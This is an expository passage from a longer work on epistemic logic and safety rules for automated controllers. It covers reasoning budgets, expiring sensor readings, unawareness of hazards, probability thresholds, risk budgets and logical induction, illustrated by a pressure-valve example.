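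An agent can sometimes establish that more reasoning will not help. Klassen and colleagues cite John McCarthy's example that you can be sure you won't work out whether the president is standing now, however long you reason. They suggest extending their logic to recognise such cases. A controller could stop reasoning and take another reading as soon as it finds a possible world where its information holds but the action is unsafe.

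It also helps to know how hard a problem is. In another of Klassen and colleagues' examples, a teacher truthfully tells a class that the exam will be easy and will cover only the first five chapters. How this helps the students is hard to explain in standard epistemic logic, which assumes they already know every consequence of what they have read. Similarly, an engineer who has found a safety proof that uses one split could tell the controller to try all single splits before anything deeper.

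### Conclusions that arrive too late

Rasmussen's logic assumes that an agent keeps its knowledge while it reasons. This requires a perfect memory and a world that does not change in the meantime, and Rasmussen grants that both assumptions are often implausible. The second is dangerous in a plant, because a controller can reason correctly from a reading and reach a conclusion that is no longer true.

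Suppose opening a valve is safe while the pressure is below 10 bar. At 10:00 the gauge shows 7 bar, and the pressure can rise by at most 1 bar per minute, so the reading guarantees safe pressure only until 10:03. If the valve takes 30 seconds to open, the controller has to start by 10:02:30. If the fallback is a plant shutdown that takes a minute and must also be complete by 10:03, the controller has to stop reasoning by 10:02. If it finishes its derivation at 10:04, it has proved only that opening the valve would have been safe a few minutes earlier.

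Every reading should therefore have a time stamp, and every conclusion an expiry time. A conclusion that depends on several readings expires as soon as any of them does, unless the controller can show that the conclusion no longer needs that reading. The controller has to derive that the action will be safe throughout, including any delay before it starts. A new reading extends the deadline only if the controller can update its derivation without starting again. If it has to start again each time, frequent readings could keep it from ever finishing.

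Klassen and colleagues mention a design by Robert Kowalski that suits this kind of rule. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, reasons for a limited time and then acts. The time limit on each round can be set so that the fallback is still available when the round ends.

### Is every budget arbitrary?

Bjerring and Skipper show that an agent that believes every easy consequence of its beliefs is logically omniscient. In any long proof that starts from the agent's beliefs and has only easy steps, the agent believes the first step, therefore the second, and so on to the conclusion. Every real reasoner must therefore miss some easy consequences, even though it seems odd to say that an agent can draw one easy inference but not the next.

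Safety reviewers can assume deductive closure without noticing. The rule "Operators always see the obvious consequences of what they know" is equivalent to deductive closure if it also applies to the conclusions operators draw, even though it sounds much weaker. Moses and Shamo avoid the problem by allowing operators only one round of deductions from the display.

Bjerring and Skipper's solution is that an agent can infer easy consequences of its beliefs but need not already believe them. If asked whether such a consequence is true, the agent can work it out on the spot and answer yes. This blocks the argument because each step uses part of the agent's budget. But if the budget resets with every question and the agent remembers its answers, someone can lead it through a proof of any length by asking the right questions in order. A rule with a budget therefore has to specify whether the budget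 applies to each question or to the whole decision.

Jago instead replies that there is never a definite fact that an agent has missed a particular trivial consequence, so nobody can rightly accuse it of that oversight. Bjerring and Skipper reject this. Jago's view would also be awkward for accident investigators such as the BEA, whose findings on Air France 447 name specific inferences that the crew failed to make.

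Neither reply explains why the budget should be ten steps rather than eleven. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, part of a 2001 doctoral thesis, Duc argues that no sharp line separates simple inferences from complicated ones. The number of steps in a proof depends on the proof system. The conclusion about the two pumps takes one step in a system with a rule for reasoning by cases, but cannot be derived in a system with only modus ponens. The number of layers of knowledge is not a reliable measure of difficulty either, since many statements with a single layer are far from obvious. Duc recommends limiting how often an agent can apply its rules rather than which rules it has, because an agent that lacks a necessary rule will never reach the conclusion, however long it thinks.

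I think this objection succeeds against any general theory of what a rational person must know, but matters much less for a safety rule. An engineer can set the budget for a particular controller from the speed of its hardware and the time before a reading expires. Bjerring and Skipper leave the number of steps and the inference rules open so that people can choose them to suit the application. The budget is still partly a matter of choice, as a speed limit is, but an inspector can check whether the controller kept to it.

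### Requiring a minimum of thought

A reasoning budget can also set the minimum reasoning an agent must do. The no-known-danger rule gives the agent an incentive to stop thinking early, and much of that incentive disappears if the rule instead reads "Do not open the valve if your information implies, with at most one case split, that the pressure is high." An agent that opens the valve breaks this rule if a search within that limit would have revealed the danger, even if the agent skipped the search and did not know of the danger. An inspector can check this afterwards by running the same search on the agent's records. This rule is weaker than the known-safe rule because the agent can still miss dangers that take two splits to find.

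Depth is better than time for such a requirement, because an inspector's computer will find the same conclusions at depth 1 as the controller's did, even if it is much faster. The deadline has to be in seconds, however, because the pressure keeps changing while the controller thinks. A rule for the valve could therefore use both:

> Search for a proof, with at most one case split, that the pressure will stay below the limit until the valve is fully open. Use only readings that have not expired. If you have not found a proof by the deadline, take the fallback.

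Before relying on this rule, engineers should time the search on the controller's own hardware, with the largest number of facts it will ever handle and with its other tasks running. If the slowest search misses the deadline, the controller will sometimes take the fallback when it could have opened the valve. They should test the timer separately, because a controller that is still searching after the deadline may no longer be able to shut the plant down in time.

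## Dangers the agent has no concept of

A controller can find a proof well before its deadline and still do harm, because its search covers only the hazards it can describe. Suppose the valve in the plant with two pumps has corroded and will burst if opened, even at low pressure. The controller has facts about pumps and pressure, but its program has no way to represent corrosion, so it cannot consider whether the valve is corroded.

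### The corroded valve

The controller's information is consistent with three possible worlds, and the pressure is low in all of them. An engineer who knows about corrosion would split each of these worlds in two, one with a sound valve and one with a corroded valve, because none of the controller's readings depends on the state of the metal. The pressure is low in all six worlds, but opening the valve is dangerous in the three where it is corroded.

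Whether the controller has made a mistake depends on the meaning of "safe". If "safe" means doing no harm of any kind, the controller started from the false premise that opening the valve is safe when the pressure is low. If it means avoiding every hazard the controller can describe, the controller's premises and conclusion are all true, even though the valve still bursts.

Better reasoning makes the controller more dangerous in this example. When it could use only modus ponens, it never derived that the pressure was low, so it left the corroded valve alone. After an upgrade lets it reason by cases, it correctly derives that the pressure is low and bursts the valve. Under the known-safe rule, an agent that misses a deduction refuses actions it could have taken, but an agent that lacks a concept can take harmful ones. The no-known-danger rule doesn't protect against this either, because an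 agent cannot explicitly know about a danger it cannot describe.

In the possible-worlds sense, what an agent knows does not depend on which concepts it has. If "safe" covers every kind of harm, the controller does not know that opening the valve is safe, because opening it is dangerous in three of the six worlds. By the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, a controller that never opens a corroded valve must have information that rules out corrosion whenever it opens one. An engineer can supply this information without giving the controller a concept of corrosion, but only if she has thought of corrosion herself. For instance, she can fit an electrical contact that breaks when the valve wall gets too thin, and program the controller to leave the valve shut while the contact is broken.

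### Awareness as a condition for knowledge

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the 1988 version, which became one of the four standard approaches to limited reasoning, each agent has a list of the statements it is aware of in each possible world. Write Aᵢφ for "agent i is aware of φ" and Eᵢφ for "agent i explicitly knows φ". Then

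> Eᵢφ ↔ Kᵢφ ∧ Aᵢφ

The controller lacks both the information and the awareness needed to know the valve's condition. If engineers added only the concept of corrosion to its program, it still could not tell whether this valve was corroded. With only a corrosion sensor, it could not interpret the readings.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish being unaware of something because one has not attended to it, lacks the concepts to think about it, or cannot process it. The limits on steps, depth and time in the previous section concern processing. Inspector Gregory, in a Sherlock Holmes story, has not attended to the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, and he understands as soon as Holmes mentions it. In an example of Robert Stalnaker's that *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* adapts, William III of England could consider whether England would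 avoid a war with France, but not whether it would avoid a nuclear war, because he had no concept of one. A checklist can help an operator who has not thought of corrosion, but an operator who has never heard of it needs an explanation.

Most later work assumes that an agent is aware of a statement exactly when it is aware of every basic statement in it. An agent that is aware of "pump 1 is running" and "the pressure is low" is aware of every statement that combines them. It also reasons perfectly within its vocabulary. If it explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ, it explicitly knows ψ, because every concept in ψ already appears in φ → ψ. Even the controller that can use only modus ponens would therefore count as explicitly knowing that the pressure is low.

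Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, points out that this assumption can be wrong, since people who understand every part of a complicated statement may still fail to connect the parts. The assumption lets economists study missing concepts separately from poor reasoning, but a safety reviewer who uses it also has to check that the agent can do the reasoning.

Another problem is that the definition requires awareness only of the concepts in the conclusion. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, imagine two geometry students who have to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. The answer follows from what both have learned, but one is unaware of a theorem about exterior angles that the proof requires. Since she is aware of the statement "the angle is 30 degrees", the 1988 definition implies that she explicitly knows it.

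Kubono and Tojo's stricter definition also depends on which worlds look the same to the agent because she is unaware of the facts that distinguish them. A chain of such worlds leads to one where the angle is not 30 degrees. She cannot rule that world out, so she does not explicitly know the answer. An engineer writing a safety rule should therefore check that the controller has every concept used in the proof of safety, as well as those in the final statement. *Unawareness of Theorems* also studies agents who are rational except that they are unaware of some theorems.

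### An impossibility theorem

Fagin and Halpern's lists contain sentences, but many models of knowledge, especially in economics, contain only states (possible worlds). These models represent a statement only by the set of states in which it is true. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proved that such models cannot represent unawareness.

Uφ means that the agent is unaware of φ. K can be any kind of knowledge that satisfies the last axiom in the table, including possible-worlds knowledge.

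| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Uφ → (¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬Kφ) | An agent unaware of φ does not know φ, and does not know that it does not know φ. |
| KU introspection | ¬KUφ | An agent never knows, of a particular φ, that it is unaware of φ. |
| AU introspection | Uφ → UUφ | An agent unaware of φ is also unaware of being unaware of φ. |
| Necessitation | If φ is true in every state, so is Kφ | An agent knows whatever is true in every state. |

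Now let φ be "the valve is corroded", and suppose that in some state the controller is unaware of φ.

1. By AU introspection, the controller is unaware of Uφ.
2. Plausibility applies to any statement, including Uφ. So the controller does not know that it does not know Uφ. In symbols, ¬K¬KUφ.
3. By KU introspection, ¬KUφ is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the controller knows ¬KUφ, which contradicts step 2.

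The controller is therefore never unaware of corrosion, and the same argument works for any other statement in the model. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, the principle that an agent knows whatever follows from a single thing it knows, does not help much. Steps 1 to 3 imply that an unaware agent fails to know some statement that is true in every state. Since such a statement follows from any other, an agent that is unaware of one thing would know nothing.

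The two conditions in the plausibility axiom are the ones Ahrenbach derived for the Air France 447 pilot. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used them in 1994 to define unawareness. But a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is in Normal Law can satisfy both conditions while having all the concepts he needs.

Dekel and colleagues use another Holmes story, based on an example by the economist John Geanakoplos, to show that dropping negative introspection does not produce a good model of unawareness. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Neither made a sound, so Holmes knows that there was no intruder. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence, so he still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a dog or no intruder. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know, so he seems to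 be unaware of this possibility. But if being unaware means having no knowledge of the possibility at any level, the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of it, which makes no sense.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on using the same states to describe how the world might be, both for the engineer who builds the model and for the agent inside it. If the engineer's states specify whether the valve is corroded, the controller's do too.

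Fritz and Lederman object that the axioms should hold only in states that represent situations the model is meant to describe, not in states included only to represent what the agent cannot rule out. By step 2, an unaware agent does not know that it does not know Uφ. This is usually represented by including a state that the agent considers possible and in which it does know Uφ. KU introspection has to fail in that state, but the theorem requires it to hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout, the other axioms hold in the actual state, and the agent is unaware of something. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) instead revises necessitation.

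Fritz and Lederman prove a second impossibility result, which concerns only the actual state. They assume that an agent aware of a statement is aware of its negation, and that an agent aware of "φ and ψ" is aware of both φ and ψ.

1. The controller is aware of "the pressure is low".
2. This is true in the same states as "the pressure is low, and the valve is either corroded or not". In a standard model, the controller is therefore aware of the longer statement as well.
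3. So it is aware of "the valve is either corroded or not", and of its negation, "the valve is both corroded and not corroded".
4. So it is aware of "the valve is corroded".

Fritz and Lederman accept standard models for attention and for the ability to conceive of something, but reject the assumption about "and". Their position is coherent but inconvenient for a safety reviewer, who needs to break a rule into its concepts and check whether the agent has each one.

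The controller cannot apply the rule "Stop if you are unaware of a relevant hazard" to corrosion, because KU introspection means it can never know that it is unaware of corrosion in particular. An engineer who tests the rule in a model that satisfies all four axioms may not notice the problem, because the controller in that model is aware of everything the model describes and so complies without ever having to stop. In tools such as MCMAS-X, the engineer can list what each agent is aware of, so the controller need not be aware of everything in the model.

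### Separate spaces for separate vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary. If we leave out the pumps, we need four sets of states to model the plant.

| Concepts | States |
|---|---|
| Pressure and corrosion | low and sound, low and corroded, high and sound, high and corroded |
| Pressure only | low, high |
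| Corrosion only | sound, corroded |
| Neither | one state that describes nothing |

Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in each poorer space, which we find by deleting whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The actual state is "low and corroded". The controller considers possible only states in the space that describes pressure alone, and once it has worked out that the pressure is low, only "low" remains. "The valve is corroded" is neither true nor false in that state.

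This blocks step 4 of the theorem's proof. The statement "the controller does not know that it is unaware of corrosion" is true in every state where it can be expressed, but it cannot be expressed in the controller's own states. The controller can therefore know everything that is true throughout its own states without knowing this statement.

An inspector who has both concepts can use this model to describe how the plant looks to the controller, but the controller cannot describe how the plant looks to her. Each can still have perfect introspection within their own vocabulary. The model is therefore useful for finding hazards that only some participants can express.

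The logic in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* supports a simpler check. It gives every statement a topic, and the topic of a compound statement combines the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant whether φ is true if its information leaves φ open or if it does not grasp the topic of φ. A rule can thus count a missing concept as ignorance, even if the statement is true in every possible world. Before installing the rule "open the valve only if the pressure is low and the valve is sound", an engineer can list its topics, pressure and the condition of the valve, and compare them with the topics the controller grasps. The comparison would show that the controller does not grasp the topic of the valve's condition, but only because someone had included that condition in the rule.

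### Knowing that something is missing

People often know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but could not say what they are. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add the quantifiers "for every statement x" (∀x) and "there is a statement x" (∃x) to Fagin and Halpern's logic. The formula

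> Eᵢ ∃x ¬Aᵢx

means that agent i explicitly knows that there is some statement it is unaware of. By contrast, if awareness is generated by basic concepts, ∃x Eᵢ¬Aᵢx is always false, because it would mean that the agent knows of a particular statement that it is unaware of it.

There are two simple ways to turn this into a safety rule, which parallel the no-known-danger rule and the known-safe rule:

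> doesᵢ(a) → ¬Eᵢ ∃x ¬Aᵢx
>
> doesᵢ(a) → Eᵢ ∀x Aᵢx

The lenient rule, on the upper line, lets the agent act unless it knows that it is missing a concept, while the strict rule below it lets the agent act only if it knows that it is missing none.

| What the agent knows about its own vocabulary | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| It knows that it is missing some concept | forbids | forbids |
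| It is unsure | forbids nothing | forbids |
| It knows that it is missing none | forbids nothing | forbids nothing |

In Halpern and Rêgo's original logic, under the usual assumptions, no agent can be unsure whether it lacks a concept, because any agent that lacks one knows that it does. Every real agent lacks some concept, so both rules would forbid everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrects this by letting each possible world have its own language. An agent is then unsure if it considers two kinds of world possible, one whose language contains nothing new to it and one whose language contains something new.

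In the revised logic, the strict rule still forbids almost every action, because hardly any agent could know that its vocabulary is complete. The lenient rule now gives overconfident agents more freedom. It lets a controller open the corroded valve if the controller knows of no gap in its vocabulary, but a controller that knows its vocabulary is incomplete must keep even a sound valve shut.

Both rules are also far too broad because x ranges over every statement. A valve controller that has no concept of opera is not dangerous for that reason. What matters is whether it is missing a concept that bears on this action. A practical rule therefore needs a list of relevant hazards:

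> Open the valve only if you have ruled out every hazard on the current list for this valve. If you cannot interpret an entry on the list, leave the valve shut and call the inspector.

This rule lets a controller open the valve if it can interpret and rule out every entry on the list. If "corrosion" is on the list, the rule stops a controller that has no concept of corrosion. The controller only has to notice that the word doesn't match anything in its program. Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic similarly allows an agent to have a label for something without understanding what the label refers to.

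The rule fails if nobody has put corrosion on the list. A reading that contradicts the controller's model should still trigger the fallback action, as it should for a shield, but a corroded valve may behave normally until it bursts.

Asking people with different knowledge makes the list more complete. In an example Schipper discusses, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Each is unaware of the possibility the other has in mind, but knows that the other is missing something. Together, they could list both. A pump engineer and a metallurgist could also list more hazards for the valve together than either could alone.

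The controller can also rely on the inspector's knowledge without sharing her concepts. If it knows that she knows that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe, whatever she had to check. This works only if "safe" in the inspector's report rules out every kind of harm and the controller doesn't replace it with its own narrower definition.

Engineers can't count on software to answer every question in this logic. Halpern and Rêgo prove that no algorithm can decide whether any given formula in the original version is valid. Checking each entry on a finite hazard list against the controller's vocabulary is much easier.

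### Discovering what is missing

An agent may also be able to learn what it is missing. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study this with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. Their agent is initially unaware of some of its actions, like someone playing a video game without reading the instructions. It has an "explore" action that may reveal one of these.

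Let D(t) be the probability that attempt t reveals a new action, if exactly one remains and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that lets the agent learn to act near-optimally, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general no algorithm can guarantee this.

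Suppose that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the attempts have success probabilities of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that the agent has still found nothing is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. In general, it is

> (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

which never falls to 1/2, however long the agent explores. If every attempt instead has a 10% chance of success, the sum is infinite and the probability of having found nothing falls below 1% after 44 attempts.

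An infinite sum of D(t) does not guarantee quick learning. The probability that every attempt fails is at most e raised to minus the sum so far, so the agent can be 99% confident of finding a missing action once the sum reaches about 4.6. If D(t) is constant, the sum reaches that level quickly. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of attempts, learning can take exponential time.

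The same arithmetic applies to a team that repeatedly reviews a plant for missing hazards. If each review is much less likely than the one before to find anything new, even an endless series of reviews may leave a substantial chance that the team has missed something. So unless the team knows how likely each review was to find an existing hazard, a long run of reviews that find nothing is weak evidence that no hazards are missing. Reviewers can improve their chances by changing the method, such as by cutting open old valves instead of rereading the same drawings.

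In other respects, the theorem is a poor guide to safety. It concerns unknown actions rather than unknown hazards, and in its model exploring cannot break anything because it never changes the state. Halpern and colleagues write that unknown states cause no major problems, because the agent can use standard techniques when it reaches one. That is reasonable in a video game, but in the plant the new state might be a burst valve. They also measure success by a long-run average, which allows large early losses. Engineers should therefore look for new hazards on test rigs or in simulations, and let the controller open the real valve only when the rule permits it.

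### After a new concept arrives

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to fit it into its existing beliefs. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle for this called reverse Bayesianism. The agent moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one, but keeps the old probabilities in the same ratios to one another.

Suppose a controller assigns a probability of 90% to low pressure and 10% to high pressure, and has never considered that the valve might burst when it opens. It then learns that a burst is possible and assigns it a probability of 20%. The controller must divide the remaining 80% in the old ratio of nine to one, which gives 72% to "the valve holds and the pressure is low" and 8% to "the valve holds and the pressure is high". If it later rules out a burst, ordinary Bayesian updating returns it to 90% and 10%.

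The principle does not determine how likely the new possibility is, so the 20% must come from another source, such as inspections of similar valves. Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. If valves mostly burst at high pressure, learning that they can burst should change the ratio between "holds at low pressure" and "holds at high pressure".

For a safety rule, the most important change is that old conclusions need to be rechecked. Before the hazard list included corrosion, the controller may have correctly derived that opening the valve avoided every hazard on the list. That is still true of the old list, but it no longer permits the action. The controller should therefore label each conclusion with the version of the list it used, just as each reading has a time stamp, and derive the conclusion again whenever the list changes.

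Testing whether a person has a concept is difficult because the question can introduce it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, 50 years before their paper, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. An operator who hears "Could the valve be corroded?" may likewise think about corrosion for the first time. An examiner should instead ask the operator to list everything that could make opening the valve dangerous, then compare the answer with the plant's list. If the operator leaves out corrosion, a follow-up question can establish whether she needs a checklist or an explanation.

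## Using degrees of belief in place of knowledge

An inspector who has checked a valve for every hazard on her list may still be only 99% sure that it is sound, because tests for corrosion sometimes miss it. A rule that required certainty would never allow the valve to be opened. The natural alternative is to let an agent act when the probability of safety is high enough. This allows for imperfect tests, but small risks add up over many actions, and standard probability theory still assumes that the agent has worked out everything its information implies.

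### Should people act only on what they know?

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend a knowledge norm of action, on which you should treat a statement as a reason for acting only if you know it. An example from Hawthorne's earlier work on lotteries shows the norm's appeal. Someone holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a single $5,000 prize, and a stranger offers her a cent for it. She reasons that the ticket will lose, that a cent is better than nothing, and that she should therefore sell. Her premise is 99.99% likely to be true, but the reasoning is clearly bad. The knowledge norm explains why it is bad, since she doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

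Decision theorists explain the mistake differently. They hold that the right choice depends on how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so selling it for one cent is a mistake, whatever the seller knows. Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon supports this view. The surgeon examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. Her knowledge doesn't seem to be enough, because removing the wrong kidney would be a catastrophe and she should still check the notes before operating. Stanley can reply that knowledge requires more evidence when more is at stake, so the surgeon doesn't know which kidney to remove until she has checked.

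The dispute has limited importance for safety rules because defenders of the knowledge norm can let people act on probabilities they know. A driver who doesn't know that the restaurant is on the left may know that it probably is, and turn left for that reason. An engineer can write "Open the valve only if you know that the probability of low pressure is at least 99%." But the agent then has to know a probability, which can take as much reasoning as knowing a fact.

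### What a 99% requirement demands of the agent

If a valve must never open at high pressure, its controller has to know that the pressure is low whenever it opens the valve. Zamir and Moses ask what the controller has to believe if the pressure must be low in only 99% of the cases where the valve opens. Write βᵢ(φ) for agent i's degree of belief in φ, which they define as the probability of φ given the agent's local state. Their main theorem is:

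> the average of βᵢ(φ) when i does a = the probability that φ is true when i does a

In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice has the order to fire, she sends Bob two copies of a message and later fires, whatever she hears back. Bob fires with her if at least one copy arrives, which has a probability of 0.99. Before they fire, he replies "Yes" if he is going to join her and "No" if he isn't, and this reply can get lost too.

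| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires when she does.

To prove the theorem, we take the runs in which the agent acts and group them by its local state at that moment. Within each group, the agent's degree of belief is by definition the probability that φ is true, so averaging the degrees of belief over the groups gives the overall probability. As before, φ must not depend on a random choice that the agent is about to make.

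The theorem limits how often an agent can act with serious doubts. Suppose φ is true in 99% of the cases where the agent acts. If the agent's belief in φ were below 0.9 in more than 10% of those cases, its average doubt would be more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which contradicts the theorem. So its belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. The same calculation shows that its belief must be at least 0.5 in at least 98% of them.

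An agent can meet the 99% requirement even if its degree of belief almost never reaches 0.99. Zamir and Moses construct such a case, which we can adapt to the valve. Suppose the pressure is low 99% of the time, and a gauge confirms that it is low in one run in a thousand and shows nothing in the rest. The controller always opens the valve, so it meets the requirement. When the gauge shows nothing, the controller's degree of belief in low pressure is 0.989/0.999, or about 0.98999. Its belief therefore reaches 0.99 in only one run in a thousand.

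An engineer can apply the 99% threshold as an average over all the times the valve opens, or as a minimum for each one. Meeting the minimum every time guarantees the average, but the average alone allows Alice to fire after receiving a "No", when she is certain that Bob won't join her. If she doesn't fire in that case, the probability that they fire together, given that she fires, rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. A safety rule should therefore set a minimum for each action.

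Like K, βᵢ describes what follows from the agent's local state, whether or not the agent has worked it out. A controller might display "99% safe" when the correct figure is 60%, and the theorem does not apply to the number on the display.

### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole plan to have a 99% chance of being safe, each step needs a chance of about 99.99%.

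If believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.99, a perfect reasoner can believe that each step is safe without believing that they all are. Deductive closure then fails even though the reasoner has overlooked no logical consequence. It can also fail in a single application of modus ponens. If φ and "if φ then ψ" each have a probability of 0.99, the probability of ψ may be only 0.98. Closure still holds for conclusions from a single premise, because whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement. With possible-worlds knowledge, by contrast, an agent that knows each step is safe also knows that they all are.

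In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Anyone who believes that each ticket will lose, and combines these beliefs, concludes that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author believes every statement in her book but also believes, from experience with earlier books, that it contains a mistake. Engineers who write a safety argument with 100 separate claims are in the same position as this author.

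Kyburg's solution was to give up the principle that a person who accepts each of several statements must also accept that all of them are true. This suits safety rules well, because an engineer can calculate the probability for the whole plan instead of inferring it from the steps. That probability depends heavily on how failures of the steps are related.

| How the failures of the 100 steps are related | Probability that all the steps are safe |
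|---|---|
| They have a single common cause, so either all fail or none do | 0.99 |
| They are independent | about 0.37 |
| Exactly one step always fails, as in the lottery | 0 |

An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can still give the plan a risk budget. The probability that at least one step does harm is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. With a budget of 1%, each of the 100 steps can have a risk of 0.01%, or one difficult step can have 0.5% and the other 99 can share the rest. An agent that chooses its steps as it goes can keep a running total of the risk and stop before a step that would exceed the budget.

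The rule has to specify what period the budget covers. If a controller treats each opening of the valve as a new plan with its own budget of 0.01%, and the failures are independent, the controller has about a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 10,000 openings.

### Certainty about every logical truth

A perfect reasoner's beliefs above a threshold can lack closure, but the reasoner is still logically omniscient. Probability theory gives every tautology a probability of 1, because a tautology is true in every possible world.

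Likewise, the controller in the plant with two pumps has to be certain that the pressure is low, whether or not it can reason by cases. It may be uncertain about its meter readings but not about what they imply. Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, noticed this difficulty in 1967. To comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

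Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, proposed a repair that replaces what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone may know p, know that p implies q and know how to use modus ponens, but not know q because she has never combined them. Until she does, she can give q a probability below 1. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires probabilities to be coherent only within a limited set of statements, and only as far as the agent's deductive abilities allow. Someone who cannot test whether a 200-digit number is prime could then give it about a 1 in 460 chance of being prime, which is roughly the proportion of primes among numbers of that size.

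Both repairs let the controller be uncertain before it makes the case split, but neither makes it safe to act on the resulting probabilities. Suppose the facts are reversed, so that the pressure is *high* if either pump is running. The controller's information now implies that opening the valve is unsafe. If it hasn't made the case split, it can still give low pressure a probability of 0.995, perhaps because the pressure is usually low, without any incoherence it can detect. A rule with a 99% threshold then lets it open the valve.

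Replacing knowledge with a probability threshold removes an important advantage of the known-safe rule, which keeps the valve shut when the controller misses a consequence of its beliefs. With a threshold, the controller in that case uses its earlier probability, which may be high enough for it to open the valve.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more demanding condition in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets daily prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 60 cents works like a probability of 60%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and use the prices to decide what to buy and sell.

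Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values consistent with the list of proved statements. A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed amount but its gains can grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

Suppose a program never opens the valve, whatever its input, and the theorem prover eventually proves this for each input separately. If the market always priced these statements at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next one. It would gain 40 cents each time without ever risking more than 60 cents. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such statements close to $1 as they come up, even if the proofs arrive much later. So it can learn to predict what a slower process of deduction will find.

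Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the condition, though it is far too slow for practical use. They prove that its prices converge to limits that obey the ordinary laws of probability. For digits of π that no fast program can predict better than chance, the algorithm learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

These results describe long-run behavior. If we replace any logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones, the new market is still a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. On each of those days, it could price the false statement "opening this valve is safe" at 99.9 cents. The condition therefore doesn't limit the error on any given day, so a controller that has to decide today cannot rely on it.

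Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a related idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices and has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. Since testing a hypothesis means taking the option it recommends, the agent might have to open the valve at high pressure to find out what happens. Engineers could still use such an agent to choose among actions that a separate check has shown to be safe.

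### Procedures that sometimes make mistakes

Engineers can sometimes get a usable error rate by studying the procedure an agent uses. The sound procedures discussed earlier never wrongly answer "Yes". Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, study procedures that make random choices and may be wrong. They call a procedure (α, β)-reliable for φ if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false.

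In one of their examples, Alice wants to know whether a number in her memory is prime. Her test picks a second number at random and does a quick calculation with both. The test always returns "Yes" if her number is prime and returns "Yes" at most half the time if it isn't, so it is (1, ½)-reliable. After ten tests with fresh random choices, a number that isn't prime has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. Repetition works here because the random choices are independent, so it does not help a controller that overlooks the same case every time.

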